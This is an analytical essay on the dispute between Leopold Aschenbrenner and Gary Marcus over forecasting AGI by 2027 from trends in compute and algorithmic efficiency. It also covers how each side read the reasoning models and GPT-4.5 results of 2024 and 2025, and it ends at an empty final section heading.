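# Gary Marcus versus Leopold Aschenbrenner on "counting the OOMs" and AGI by 2027

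## The June 2024 forecast and how it was calculated

"Counting the OOMs" is a way of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence by adding up orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is about a factor of three. The phrase comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he adds up the growth in computing power and in algorithms behind language models and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". A day later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *AGI by 2027?* (2024) that the central chart was arbitrary and its data points imaginary. They disagree about what anyone can infer about future abilities from a measured trend in inputs such as chips and money.

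Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, where he worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for what it considered a leak of sensitive information. He says he was asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document. He describes his essay as based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

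Marcus wrote the book *Taming Silicon Valley* partly out of frustration at how little American lawmakers had done to rein in technology companies. He has long been skeptical of deep learning, the technique underlying language models. One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes lists limits that Marcus had predicted and later models passed.

### What counts as AGI

Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer and, by extension, nearly any remote job. He complains that some people now use the term to mean a really good chatbot. He says that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law. He singles out AI research because he argues in the next chapter that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

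He envisions a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company would onboard like a new employee. It would message its colleagues, use their software, and work alone for the equivalent of weeks to finish a large project.

Aschenbrenner starts with three language models from OpenAI, which are programs that learn to predict text. GPT-2 (2019) could string together a few plausible sentences and could barely count to five, so he likens it to a preschooler. He compares GPT-3 (2020), which could write simple marketing copy and do very basic arithmetic, to an elementary schooler. GPT-4 (2023) could write and debug fairly sophisticated code and outscored most high-school students on exams such as the SAT, so he calls it a smart high schooler. He concedes that comparing models with children is difficult and flawed, but he relies on the comparison for the rest of the chapter.

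What turns this ladder into a forecast is the claim that models get predictably better with each OOM of effective compute. Effective compute is the computation that goes into training a model, multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a lab that adopts it has, in effect, a computer ten times as large. Counting in powers of ten turns the multiplication into addition:

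OOMs of effective compute = log₁₀(growth in training compute) + log₁₀(gain in algorithmic efficiency)

To support his claim that models improve "predictably", Aschenbrenner cites research showing that a model's error in predicting text falls steadily with scale, and a consistent trend that OpenAI reported on coding problems over 6 OOMs. He also cites MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which forecasters badly underestimated progress. The best models scored about 5% in 2021. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, but the actual score was 50%. By 2024 it was over 90%. This is decent evidence that exam scores rise with scale, and faster than people expect, but it doesn't show whether the ability to do a job improves in the same way.

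### The two drivers on the scale

Training compute is the easier one to measure. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Aschenbrenner uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends: about 4×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3×10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵ for GPT-4. He reads these as an increase of 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (The lowest estimate for GPT-4 really gives 2,000 times, or 3.3 OOMs, but nothing much hangs on that.)

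Spread over four years, this comes to nearly 1 OOM a year. The trend for leading models over the past 15 years is only about 0.5 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to an overhang, because labs could make the leap from a small experiment (GPT-2) to an entire data center (GPT-3) only once. Mainly because of increased spending, even the slower trend far exceeds Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, which he puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade.

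Aschenbrenner regards another 2 OOMs of compute as very likely between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. That would take a training cluster (a large group of chips working on one model) costing tens of billions of dollars. A third OOM, which he calls "plausible", would take a cluster costing more than $100 billion.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to see from outside because the leading labs stopped publishing their methods. The best record comes from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the computation needed for a given performance on it fell by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four years at that rate add up to 2 OOMs, so a lab could match a four-year-old result with a hundredth of the computation.

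Aschenbrenner backs this up with prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had at its own, despite being far more capable. He also estimates that the cost of getting half the MATH problems right fell almost 1,000 times in under two years, though the two steps he describes, of roughly 20 and 30 times, multiply to 600. These are all costs of running a model, and he admits that they may not track the cost of training one, which his calculation needs. The prices are therefore better evidence of fast progress in general than of 0.5 OOM in particular.

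Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The full trend would give 2, but he allows for less because GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished GPT-4's initial training by 2022. He estimates a further 1 to 3 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 2. The upper part of that range allows for a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, the network design that all these models use. He estimates that such a breakthrough would contribute very roughly a factor of ten.

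### The sum

| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (outside the total) | Base model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner writes that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute. The arithmetic works, since three months contain about 130,000 minutes. But the full range of 3 to 6 OOMs is very wide, from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a million.

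The best guess of 5 OOMs is also higher than the trends behind it imply. Two drivers each growing at 0.5 OOM a year give 4 OOMs in four years, or a factor of 10,000 rather than the headline 100,000. That is less than even the low estimate of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so the trends alone don't produce the "GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized" jump that the chapter predicts. If algorithms contribute their best guess of 2 OOMs, compute has to contribute the other 3, which requires the cluster costing over $100 billion.

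Later in the essay, Aschenbrenner projects the size of the largest training clusters year by year. If the trend held, a cluster ten times the size of GPT-4's would arrive in about 2024, one a hundred times the size in about 2026, and one a thousand times the size only in about 2028. The 2028 cluster would contain the equivalent of about 10 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) and draw about 10 gigawatts, as much as a small or medium-sized American state. Press reports also dated a $100 billion cluster from Microsoft and OpenAI to 2028.

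The chapter uses a four-year period, including for its sum of algorithmic gains. At 1 OOM a year, four years of growth gives 4 OOMs, so reaching "100,000x", or 5 OOMs, would require spending to grow faster than the trend. Counting from 2022, the year the cluster table assigns to GPT-4, would add a fifth year and account for the missing OOM.

### The chart

The chart that Marcus attacked illustrates this sum by plotting the past and projected growth of effective compute over time. Marcus describes it as having two vertical axes, with effective compute on the left and human abilities on the right. The right axis runs from preschooler through elementary schooler and smart high schooler to AI researcher or engineer.

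Aschenbrenner calls the values rough estimates in his caption and limits the graph to base models, meaning language models after their initial training on large amounts of text but before anyone tunes them or gives them tools. The graph does not show unhobbling.

The historical part of the left-hand vertical scale is based on Epoch AI's estimates of computation and a rougher estimate for algorithms. No test determines the positions of the levels on the right-hand scale. Aschenbrenner placed the first three according to his impression of what each model could do, and he placed the top one by assuming that a similar number of OOMs will produce a similar improvement.

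### Unhobbling and the remote worker

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Until recently, people had language models answer hard math problems immediately, without working through them. A person would also do badly that way. By his figures, prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on math and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. Training on human feedback made a small model as popular with human raters as one more than 100 times larger.

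METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks, which are closer to real work. The base model scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. Better tuning, tools and scaffolding (software that organizes a model's calls into plans, attempts and checks) then raised the score to nearly 40%.

These multipliers don't convert neatly into OOMs. A factor of 100 in rater preference and a factor of 10 on math problems measure different things, and neither necessarily holds on other tasks. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, and although he judges the gains from unhobbling to be roughly similar in size to those from the other two drivers, he leaves them out of the 3 to 6 OOMs. This is easy to miss because he lists the three drivers together at the top of the chapter, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* mistakenly includes unhobbling in the 3 to 6.

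Aschenbrenner leaves it out of the sum, but it is still a major part of his forecast. He thinks an AI remote worker will probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better". In his account, three missing abilities make up most of the gap.

Onboarding is needed because GPT-4 resembled a bright new hire five minutes after arrival, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. Aschenbrenner suggests lengthening the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Context had already grown from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and a grammar in its context, Gemini could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet.

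Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while working on a question, rather than during training. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently before it went wrong or got stuck, which corresponds to a few minutes of thought. Hundreds of thousands of tokens would correspond to a working week. Millions of tokens, about 4 OOMs more than GPT-4 managed, would correspond to several months. He guesses that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach a model to plan and catch its own errors, so that it could use the extra time.

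To estimate how much training those 4 OOMs would replace, he uses a result from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Andy Jones found in 2021 that about 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of extra training. At that rate, 4 OOMs of test-time compute would replace 3.3 OOMs of training, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 3 and compares to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This would come on top of the 3 to 6 OOMs in the sum. His estimate applies only "if a similar relationship held", which is a big assumption. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can search ahead and know when it has found something good, whereas a month-long software project offers no such signal until late, if at all.

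Aschenbrenner considered computer use the most straightforward. He compared ChatGPT in 2024 to a person in a sealed box whom others could only text. He expected models that handle images as well as text to learn to operate a computer as people do, joining video calls, sending email, reading shared documents and running developer tools.

He also expected the economic effect to arrive suddenly. Companies have to rebuild their workflows to benefit from a half-capable model, which is slow enough that an AI remote worker might arrive before they finish. Using the remote worker would require far fewer changes.

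### The essay's own doubts

Aschenbrenner says the error bars are large. His most detailed worry is the data wall, the point where useful human-written training text runs out. Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates cuts that to about 30 trillion, and much of what remains is junk. Training repeatedly on the same text helps for a while, but by about 16 passes the benefit is almost nothing. Without something new, he writes, labs would hit a plateau despite their massive investments, and he sees "a very real chance things stall out".

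He still bets against it, because industry insiders sounded confident and he thought models could learn much more from each page. He compares current training to skimming a math textbook, whereas a student rereads, discusses and tries the exercises. His precedent is AlphaGo, which first imitated human games and then surpassed the world's best Go players by playing millions of games against itself. The labs would need an equivalent for language, and their results were secret, so the reader has to rely mainly on his judgment here. He adds that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots or the decade-long trends might break, and that a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner.

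The chapter ends with an addendum on why the years around 2027 deserve special attention. Aschenbrenner used to think it arbitrary to favor this decade over any other. He changed his mind because he came to see the uncertainty as being about how many OOMs of effective compute AGI will take, and effective compute is growing unusually fast in the 2020s. He expects it to grow by more than 10 OOMs over the decade.

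Suppose, for example, that AGI is equally likely to need any amount up to 20 OOMs beyond GPT-4, so each OOM adds a 5% chance. At 5 OOMs in four years, the chance of AGI arriving is about 6% a year. If progress then slows to 0.2 OOM a year, the chance falls to 1% a year.

Aschenbrenner does expect a drop. Spending on a single cluster can't go far beyond a trillion dollars, and after that it can grow only about as fast as the economy, perhaps 2% a year. Chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only once. Algorithmic progress should slow once most of the technical talent already works on it, though he is least sure of this. If the scale-up of the next five to ten years does not produce AGI, he writes, "it might be a long way out". His forecast is therefore for the modal year, the single most likely one, which he places later this decade. He allows that the median, the date by which AGI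 is as likely as not, may be much later for anyone who thinks the problem is hard.

### How strong a claim, and for when

The addendum is more cautious than the text before it. Near the start of the chapter, Aschenbrenner claims that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027, which could be true at odds of one in four. After the calculation, he writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", which reads as a prediction. A paragraph later, he asks readers only to take the possibility extremely seriously. As *Summary of Situational Awareness* points out, he doesn't attach a probability to any of these statements. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against "on course" but much weaker evidence against "strikingly plausible".

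The dates vary as well. In the first chapter, the end of 2027 is the deadline for what models will be able to do. Much later, in a chapter about the government's role, Aschenbrenner expects AI to outcompete people with PhDs in raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. He expects drop-in remote workers to start widely automating software engineering and other cognitive jobs only "by 2027/28", and labs to be training models on the $100 billion-plus cluster by the same date.

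## Marcus's objections and the replies to them

Aschenbrenner argued against Marcus in the essay itself, before Marcus had written about it. Aschenbrenner writes that skeptics keep announcing what deep learning will never do, and that new models keep proving them wrong. In a footnote that links to two blog posts, he gives Marcus as an example, writing that GPT-3 solved the "walls" Marcus predicted after GPT-2 and that GPT-4 solved the ones he predicted after GPT-3.

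### The walls after GPT-2 and GPT-3

The first post is *My Bet* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. For example, GPT-2 gave 24 as the number of cookies when someone puts one on each of four plates. Alexander tried nine of these prompts on an improved version of GPT-3 and judged five to seven of the answers correct, depending on how strict one is. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the improved version 4.5 out of 6. This version was newer than the "clunky old GPT-3" of 2020 that Aschenbrenner puts on his ladder.

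Another problem is that Alexander retested only GPT-3's failures. If a model's answers vary from run to run, it will get some old failures right the second time by luck. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Ernest Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that the original GPT-3 had 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. At that success rate of 45%, luck alone could give nearly 3 out of 6, so a score of 4.5 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks.

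The second post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, is more convincing. GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly, which luck can't explain. Commenters pointed out that the prompts were famous by then and were probably in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers, which slightly weakens that objection.

It is less clear whether Marcus had predicted these walls. In the passages that Alexander quotes, Marcus lists what the models got wrong and calls GPT-2 a sign that it was time to consider other approaches, but he doesn't say that a larger model would fail on the same prompts. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Alexander had already allowed that someone could fix every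 specific complaint about ELIZA, an early chatbot, and still not have an intelligent program.

The footnote is therefore a fair warning that Marcus's examples have been poor guides to what the next model can't do, but it doesn't settle whether something general is missing. A sensible test of that, proposed in the GPT-4 post, is for Marcus to write new prompts that GPT-4 fails on and that GPT-5 mostly still fails on.

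### GPT-4 as a high schooler

In his post on the essay, Marcus denies that GPT-4 is equivalent to a smart high schooler. He says it does some things better, some worse and "very few reliably". Even if it had a robot body, he wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store, which are jobs high schoolers often do. He says it can write an average term paper, but smart high schoolers also take original ideas to science fairs and build computer systems on their own.

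Marcus's lifeguard is a bad example, because Aschenbrenner's AGI only has to do remote work. Reliability and original ideas are much better examples, since an AI researcher needs both.

Aschenbrenner concedes that GPT-4 is "still somewhat uneven", but he thinks most of its raw intelligence is there and attributes most of its limitations to hobbling. He has decent evidence that hobbling explains some failures. By his figures, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering, and 14 to 23% with scaffolding from Devin, an early coding agent. On another set of coding problems, GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding outperformed GPT-4 without it.

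Still, Devin left more than three quarters of SWE-bench unsolved, and the result doesn't show whether better tools would solve the rest. Hobbling can explain any failure unless someone says in advance which failures should disappear and when.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, extends the objection to the lower levels. GPT-3 was much better than elementary schoolers at most academic tasks and much worse at learning a new skill from a few examples. This is a stronger objection to the forecast than the lifeguard example, because if models never matched children of any age, it's hard to measure the jump that Aschenbrenner expects to happen again.

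### The two axes

Marcus's most serious objection is that the chart's double axis "makes no sense, and presupposes its own conclusion". He says that the numbers on the left are arbitrary, as is their relation to the human levels on the right, and that every data point is imaginary.

That last claim is wrong about the compute used to train past models, which outsiders can estimate. Estimates for GPT-4 span a factor of five, or 0.7 OOM, which matters little on a chart that covers about ten OOMs.

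Aschenbrenner also defends the link between the axes, calling it a misconception that scaling improves only a model's error in predicting text. He argues that performance on practical tasks also rises steadily when measured the right way, as it did on OpenAI's coding problems. This is a reasonable point about benchmarks, although researchers who can choose the measure after seeing the results have a good chance of finding one that rises smoothly. A smooth curve for coding problems also has no point that corresponds to being able to do an AI researcher's work.

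OOMs can be measured, which supports much of the left axis but not the right one. Piper calls the right axis "completely invented" and asks why the automated researcher belongs six OOMs above GPT-4 instead of five, seven or ten.

The forecast date depends heavily on where Aschenbrenner places the label for an automated researcher, and Marcus is right that the placement is arbitrary. Aschenbrenner's best guess is a pace of 5 OOMs in the four years to the end of 2027. At that pace, an automated researcher arrives at the end of 2027 if it needs 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4, in mid-2029 if it needs 7, and at the end of 2031 if it needs 10. At the slower pace of the measured trends, 1 OOM a year, the dates become the end of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

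It doesn't follow that AGI by 2027 was implausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied to Aschenbrenner that it was plausible because people knew too little to rule it out. They had "no idea what the distance is to human-level research". Piper found this more persuasive than either side's confidence. Yudkowsky's argument is probably the best defense of the essay's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", but not knowing the distance is no reason to believe its stronger claim that "we are on course".

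### Problems that may not yield to scale

Marcus also says that Aschenbrenner assumes all further progress will be the same as past progress. He lists hallucination (confident false statements), planning and reasoning as qualitative problems that remain unsolved. He adds that synthetic data (training text that models generate) may be less useful than natural data, and that energy and computing power are limited.

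Marcus's criticism that the graph ignores all this is unfair to the essay as a whole. Aschenbrenner gives the data wall its own section and devotes a later chapter to the industrial build-out, in which he expects American electricity production to grow by tens of percent. Some critics also overstated the energy problem by mistaking effective compute for physical compute. In the comments on Marcus's post, one reader took the chart to mean a million times GPT-4's computing capacity, while another pointed out that only about 2 of the 6 OOMs were physical compute.

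Both men think a shortage of training data could block progress, but they disagree about how likely that is. Aschenbrenner cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed that it would not. Aschenbrenner also says that in deep learning some version of the obvious idea tends to work eventually, after many failed projects. He adds that current models are trained mostly on junk from the web, so using the same computation on excellent text might produce a much more capable model. He offers this as an intuition, without experimental evidence.

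Marcus and Aschenbrenner are closer on planning and reasoning than their tone suggests. Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a bigger base model to learn month-long projects by itself. He notes that hardly anyone publishes a complete record of their thinking over a month's work, so models have had little chance to learn how people notice errors and start again. He says this will take "a new kind of training". In 2023, commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* noticed that GPT-4 tended to fail when the obvious approach was wrong and it had to backtrack. One suspected a similar cause, that published solutions leave out the false starts.

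Marcus counts this as an unsolved problem, while Aschenbrenner thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough. A chart of base models can't be used to settle the disagreement, because it leaves out the step they disagree about. Skeptics have been wrong before. Experts used to tell Piper that deep learning could never be used for programming, but by 2024 programming had become one of language models' strongest abilities. That is a good reason to distrust a confident "never", but it doesn't show when the remaining problems will be solved.

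### Was progress already behind the curve?

Marcus writes that GPT-4 existed in August 2022 and that he can't think of "a single measure" on which any 2024 model beats it by as much as it beat the best model of 2020. The two periods are roughly equal in length, so the comparison is fair.

The MATH benchmark is an obvious place to look. The original GPT-4 scored between 42.5% and 52.9% on it, depending on the test. Taking 5% for GPT-3, 50% for GPT-4 and 90% for the best model of mid-2024 gives this comparison:

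| Way of measuring the gain | 5% to 50% | 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 45 | 40 |
| Factor by which errors fell | 1.9 | 5 |
| Factor by which the odds of a right answer rose | 19 | 9 |

The comparison favors Marcus when measured in percentage points, partly for the trivial reason that a model starting at 50% can gain at most 50 more. It also favors him in odds (right answers per wrong answer), although a final score of 95% would make that a tie. It clearly goes against him when measured in errors.

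Anyone worried about reliability, as Marcus is, should probably care most about errors. If a model must get all ten steps of a job right, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts at 50% accuracy per step, and about once in three at 90%. The error rate therefore gives Marcus the single measure he wanted, and it fits his complaint about GPT-4 rather well.

MATH may make progress look greater than it was, though. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, Aschenbrenner puts the earlier GPT-4 at about 40%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached about 60% by taking the most common answer from 32 attempts, which lowered the error rate by a factor of only 1.5. Much of the gain on MATH also came from better tuning, which raised GPT-4 itself from about 50% to 72%, so the gain is weak evidence of what larger base models would do.

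Whether progress was "behind the curve" also depends on where the forecast put the curve in June 2024. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by 1.5 to 2 OOMs of compute and 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress, or 2.5 to 4 in all. At 1 OOM a year, the 22 months from August 2022 to June 2024 would add fewer than 2. The 2024 models should therefore have led GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 led GPT-3, which is roughly what Marcus observed. Even if his observation is accepted, it is poor evidence against the forecast.

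### The trillion-pound baby

Marcus dismisses the extrapolation as "trillion pound baby stuff". The phrase refers to a joke about a parent who sees a newborn double in weight and assumes the doubling will continue. Piper gives the punch line as "my baby will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds" in *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* (2024). Marcus later used the same comparison on X against a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

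The arithmetic is easy to check. A baby that doubles in weight every three months doubles 40 times by age ten, so a 7-pound newborn reaches

7 × 2⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7 trillion pounds

The parent predicts 39 more doublings after seeing only one. The forecast is already wrong by the child's first birthday, when it gives a weight of 112 pounds.

Aschenbrenner is extrapolating from a much longer record. He combines the original scaling research with later estimates and finds a consistent trend across more than 15 OOMs of effective compute, or about 50 doublings. Another 5 OOMs would lengthen that record by a third. But this trend is in how well models predict text. His comparison of models with humans at different levels of ability uses three models spread over 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so another 5 would roughly double that range.

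Doubting a trend too early is also a mistake, as Piper's example of solar power shows. The International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that growth in solar installations would level off, but they kept growing by about 25% a year, so extending the trend would have given better forecasts.

Aschenbrenner cites the MATH benchmark, where the median machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic than the professional forecasters. This is strong evidence that experts can underestimate AI, but it is an awkward argument for extrapolating trends, because the benchmark's creators had done that themselves. They wrote in 2021 that, if scaling trends continued, making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Google's Minerva then reached 50% by taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at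 each problem. Their extrapolation was too pessimistic at least partly because people changed how they used the models.

Piper replies that a forecaster has to know what drives the curve. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, forecasters could estimate how contagious the virus was, and they knew that infections had to level off once everyone had been exposed. For solar power, they needed to study how manufacturers kept cutting their costs. Nobody needs a theory of growth to forecast how a baby will grow, because everyone has seen adults.

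By that standard, extending the compute trend to 2027 was reasonable. Spending drives its growth, outsiders can track orders for chips and electricity, and Aschenbrenner puts the ceiling at around a trillion dollars per cluster, well above what his forecast requires. The case for extending the trend in algorithmic efficiency is weaker because, although gains have been fairly steady for a decade, future gains depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

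The ability to do a researcher's job raises a different problem. Piper points out that general reasoning isn't measured well enough to describe its growth as a trend line at all. The baby joke doesn't quite fit here either, because a baby's weight can be measured.

### Where Marcus agreed

Marcus does recommend the manuscript for what he considers a very good, though unoriginal, case that society is "woefully underprepared for AGI whenever it comes". He credits Yudkowsky with having said so for years, and writes that readers should worry however much time is left. Piper quotes this with approval and adds that people can take the possibility of AGI in 2027 seriously without expecting it.

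Marcus and Aschenbrenner disagree about how to prepare. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build AGI before China does, and expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Marcus calls the industry's self-regulation a farce and wants lawmakers to rein in the companies.

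## How both sides read the results of late 2024 and 2025

Three months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. Earlier models could reason step by step when prompted, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

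On AIME, a 15-problem exam for the best high-school mathematicians in America, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of o1's 64 answers to each problem raised that to 83%. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning or for thinking during the exam (test-time compute).

Aschenbrenner had guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct itself, so o1 was a clear success for his unhobbling forecast. He was also about right that the amount would be small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts pretraining, the initial training on text, at about 100 times the computation of all later training in most models before then.

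Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, a gain of about 1 OOM. Aschenbrenner had suggested that test-time compute might eventually be worth 3 OOMs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because he assumed a model that could work usefully for the equivalent of months.

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a successor, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a model adapts to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-3 had scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra test-time compute, about 2.2 OOMs, roughly halved its errors. François Chollet, who co-founded the organization behind the test, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

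The o3 demonstration impressed Marcus too, but he wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* that many basic problems remained unsolved and that nobody should take demos seriously until outsiders could test the product. He added in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread* that the best humans still did better and that Chollet himself agreed o3 wasn't AGI.

### The "shell game"

Marcus had already objected to the new approach in November 2024, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced "a new scaling law" for test-time compute. Marcus considered this a deceptive switch, because the industry had promised that larger models would keep improving predictably, then started calling something else "scaling" when unreleased large models reportedly fell short.

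He guessed that test-time compute works best in closed domains such as math, where a lab can generate plenty of reliable training data. A program can check a numerical answer or run a piece of code and reward the model when it is right, but there is no comparable check for a business plan.

OpenAI's own results fit this guess fairly well. Human graders strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for math, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. On the GPQA science questions, the error rate fell from 40.5% to 7.2% in physics, but only from 38.4% to 30.8% in biology. Both subjects are equally easy to mark, though, so the size of the improvement may depend on how much calculation a question needs.

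Marcus also complained about how the word "scaling" was being used. It used to mean that a lab could predict a model's performance from its data and computing power, but he wrote that it now meant only that someone thought the model would get better and wasn't sure by how much.

This is fair to the executives Marcus was quoting, but he exaggerates what they had before. Nobody had a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its computing power. The original scaling laws predicted only how well a model would predict text, as Marcus himself pointed out in 2022 when he argued that predicting words was not the same as comprehension.

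The charge is also weaker against Aschenbrenner because he listed unhobbling as a separate driver of progress before o1 existed. But he never gave a rate for it, which makes that part of his forecast harder to prove wrong.

### Had pure scaling failed?

In February 2025, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus restated his prediction that adding data and parameters would stop helping before it fixed hallucinations or silly errors. Six days later, in the Fortune article *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and chips would produce AGI, and that the premise had failed. He took OpenAI's latest roadmap as an implicit admission that bigger clusters and more data wouldn't be enough to reach GPT-5.

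Marcus's main example was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. It generated an account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened, and it couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. These are real failures, but Marcus doesn't report how often Grok 2 made similar ones, so they can't show how much the extra computing power helped. Some of his other evidence, such as the cancellation of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget, has little to do with scaling.

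Marcus conceded that test-time compute would help for a while on some kinds of problems. He was arguing against the view that "scale is all you need", which Aschenbrenner didn't hold. Aschenbrenner had written that training on ever more web text would plateau without something new.

GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, came out eight days after the article. It had far more pretraining than GPT-4 but no o1-style reasoning. Marcus called it "mostly a nothing burger" the same day in *Hot take*. Fortune (2025) attributed his verdict to the lack of a clear leap across the board.

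This time Marcus's critics conceded a good deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, thought Marcus had judged too early to have an informed opinion, but he agreed that the benchmarks were "clearly disappointing, in ways that should inform our expectations". He liked the model's writing and knowledge. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions on a factual quiz, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, but did worse than the reasoning models on real software engineering tasks. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o, and he pushed back his estimate of when AGI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo also pushed back his median estimate, to 2028.

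Others argued that GPT-4.5 performed just as expected for its training compute. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had found that ten times the training compute usually adds about 10 points on GPQA and 20 on MATH. People were unimpressed even though GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 20 points on GPQA.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend from the eight text-only Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months of each other, so differences between them should mostly reflect computing power. When the trend is extended to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 falls on or above the line.

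GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and at Aschenbrenner's rate better algorithms should have added nearly another OOM of effective compute by then. Matching the trend for computing power alone is therefore a rather low bar, because a model that did so would still be behind the trend for effective compute.

"Scaling has failed" can mean that another OOM no longer brings the usual improvement, or that the improvement isn't worth ten times the money. GPT-4.5 is evidence against the first claim and mostly supports the second. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that pretraining wasn't the best place to use computing power in 2025 because reasoning still offered so many easy gains.

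### GPT-5 and the trend

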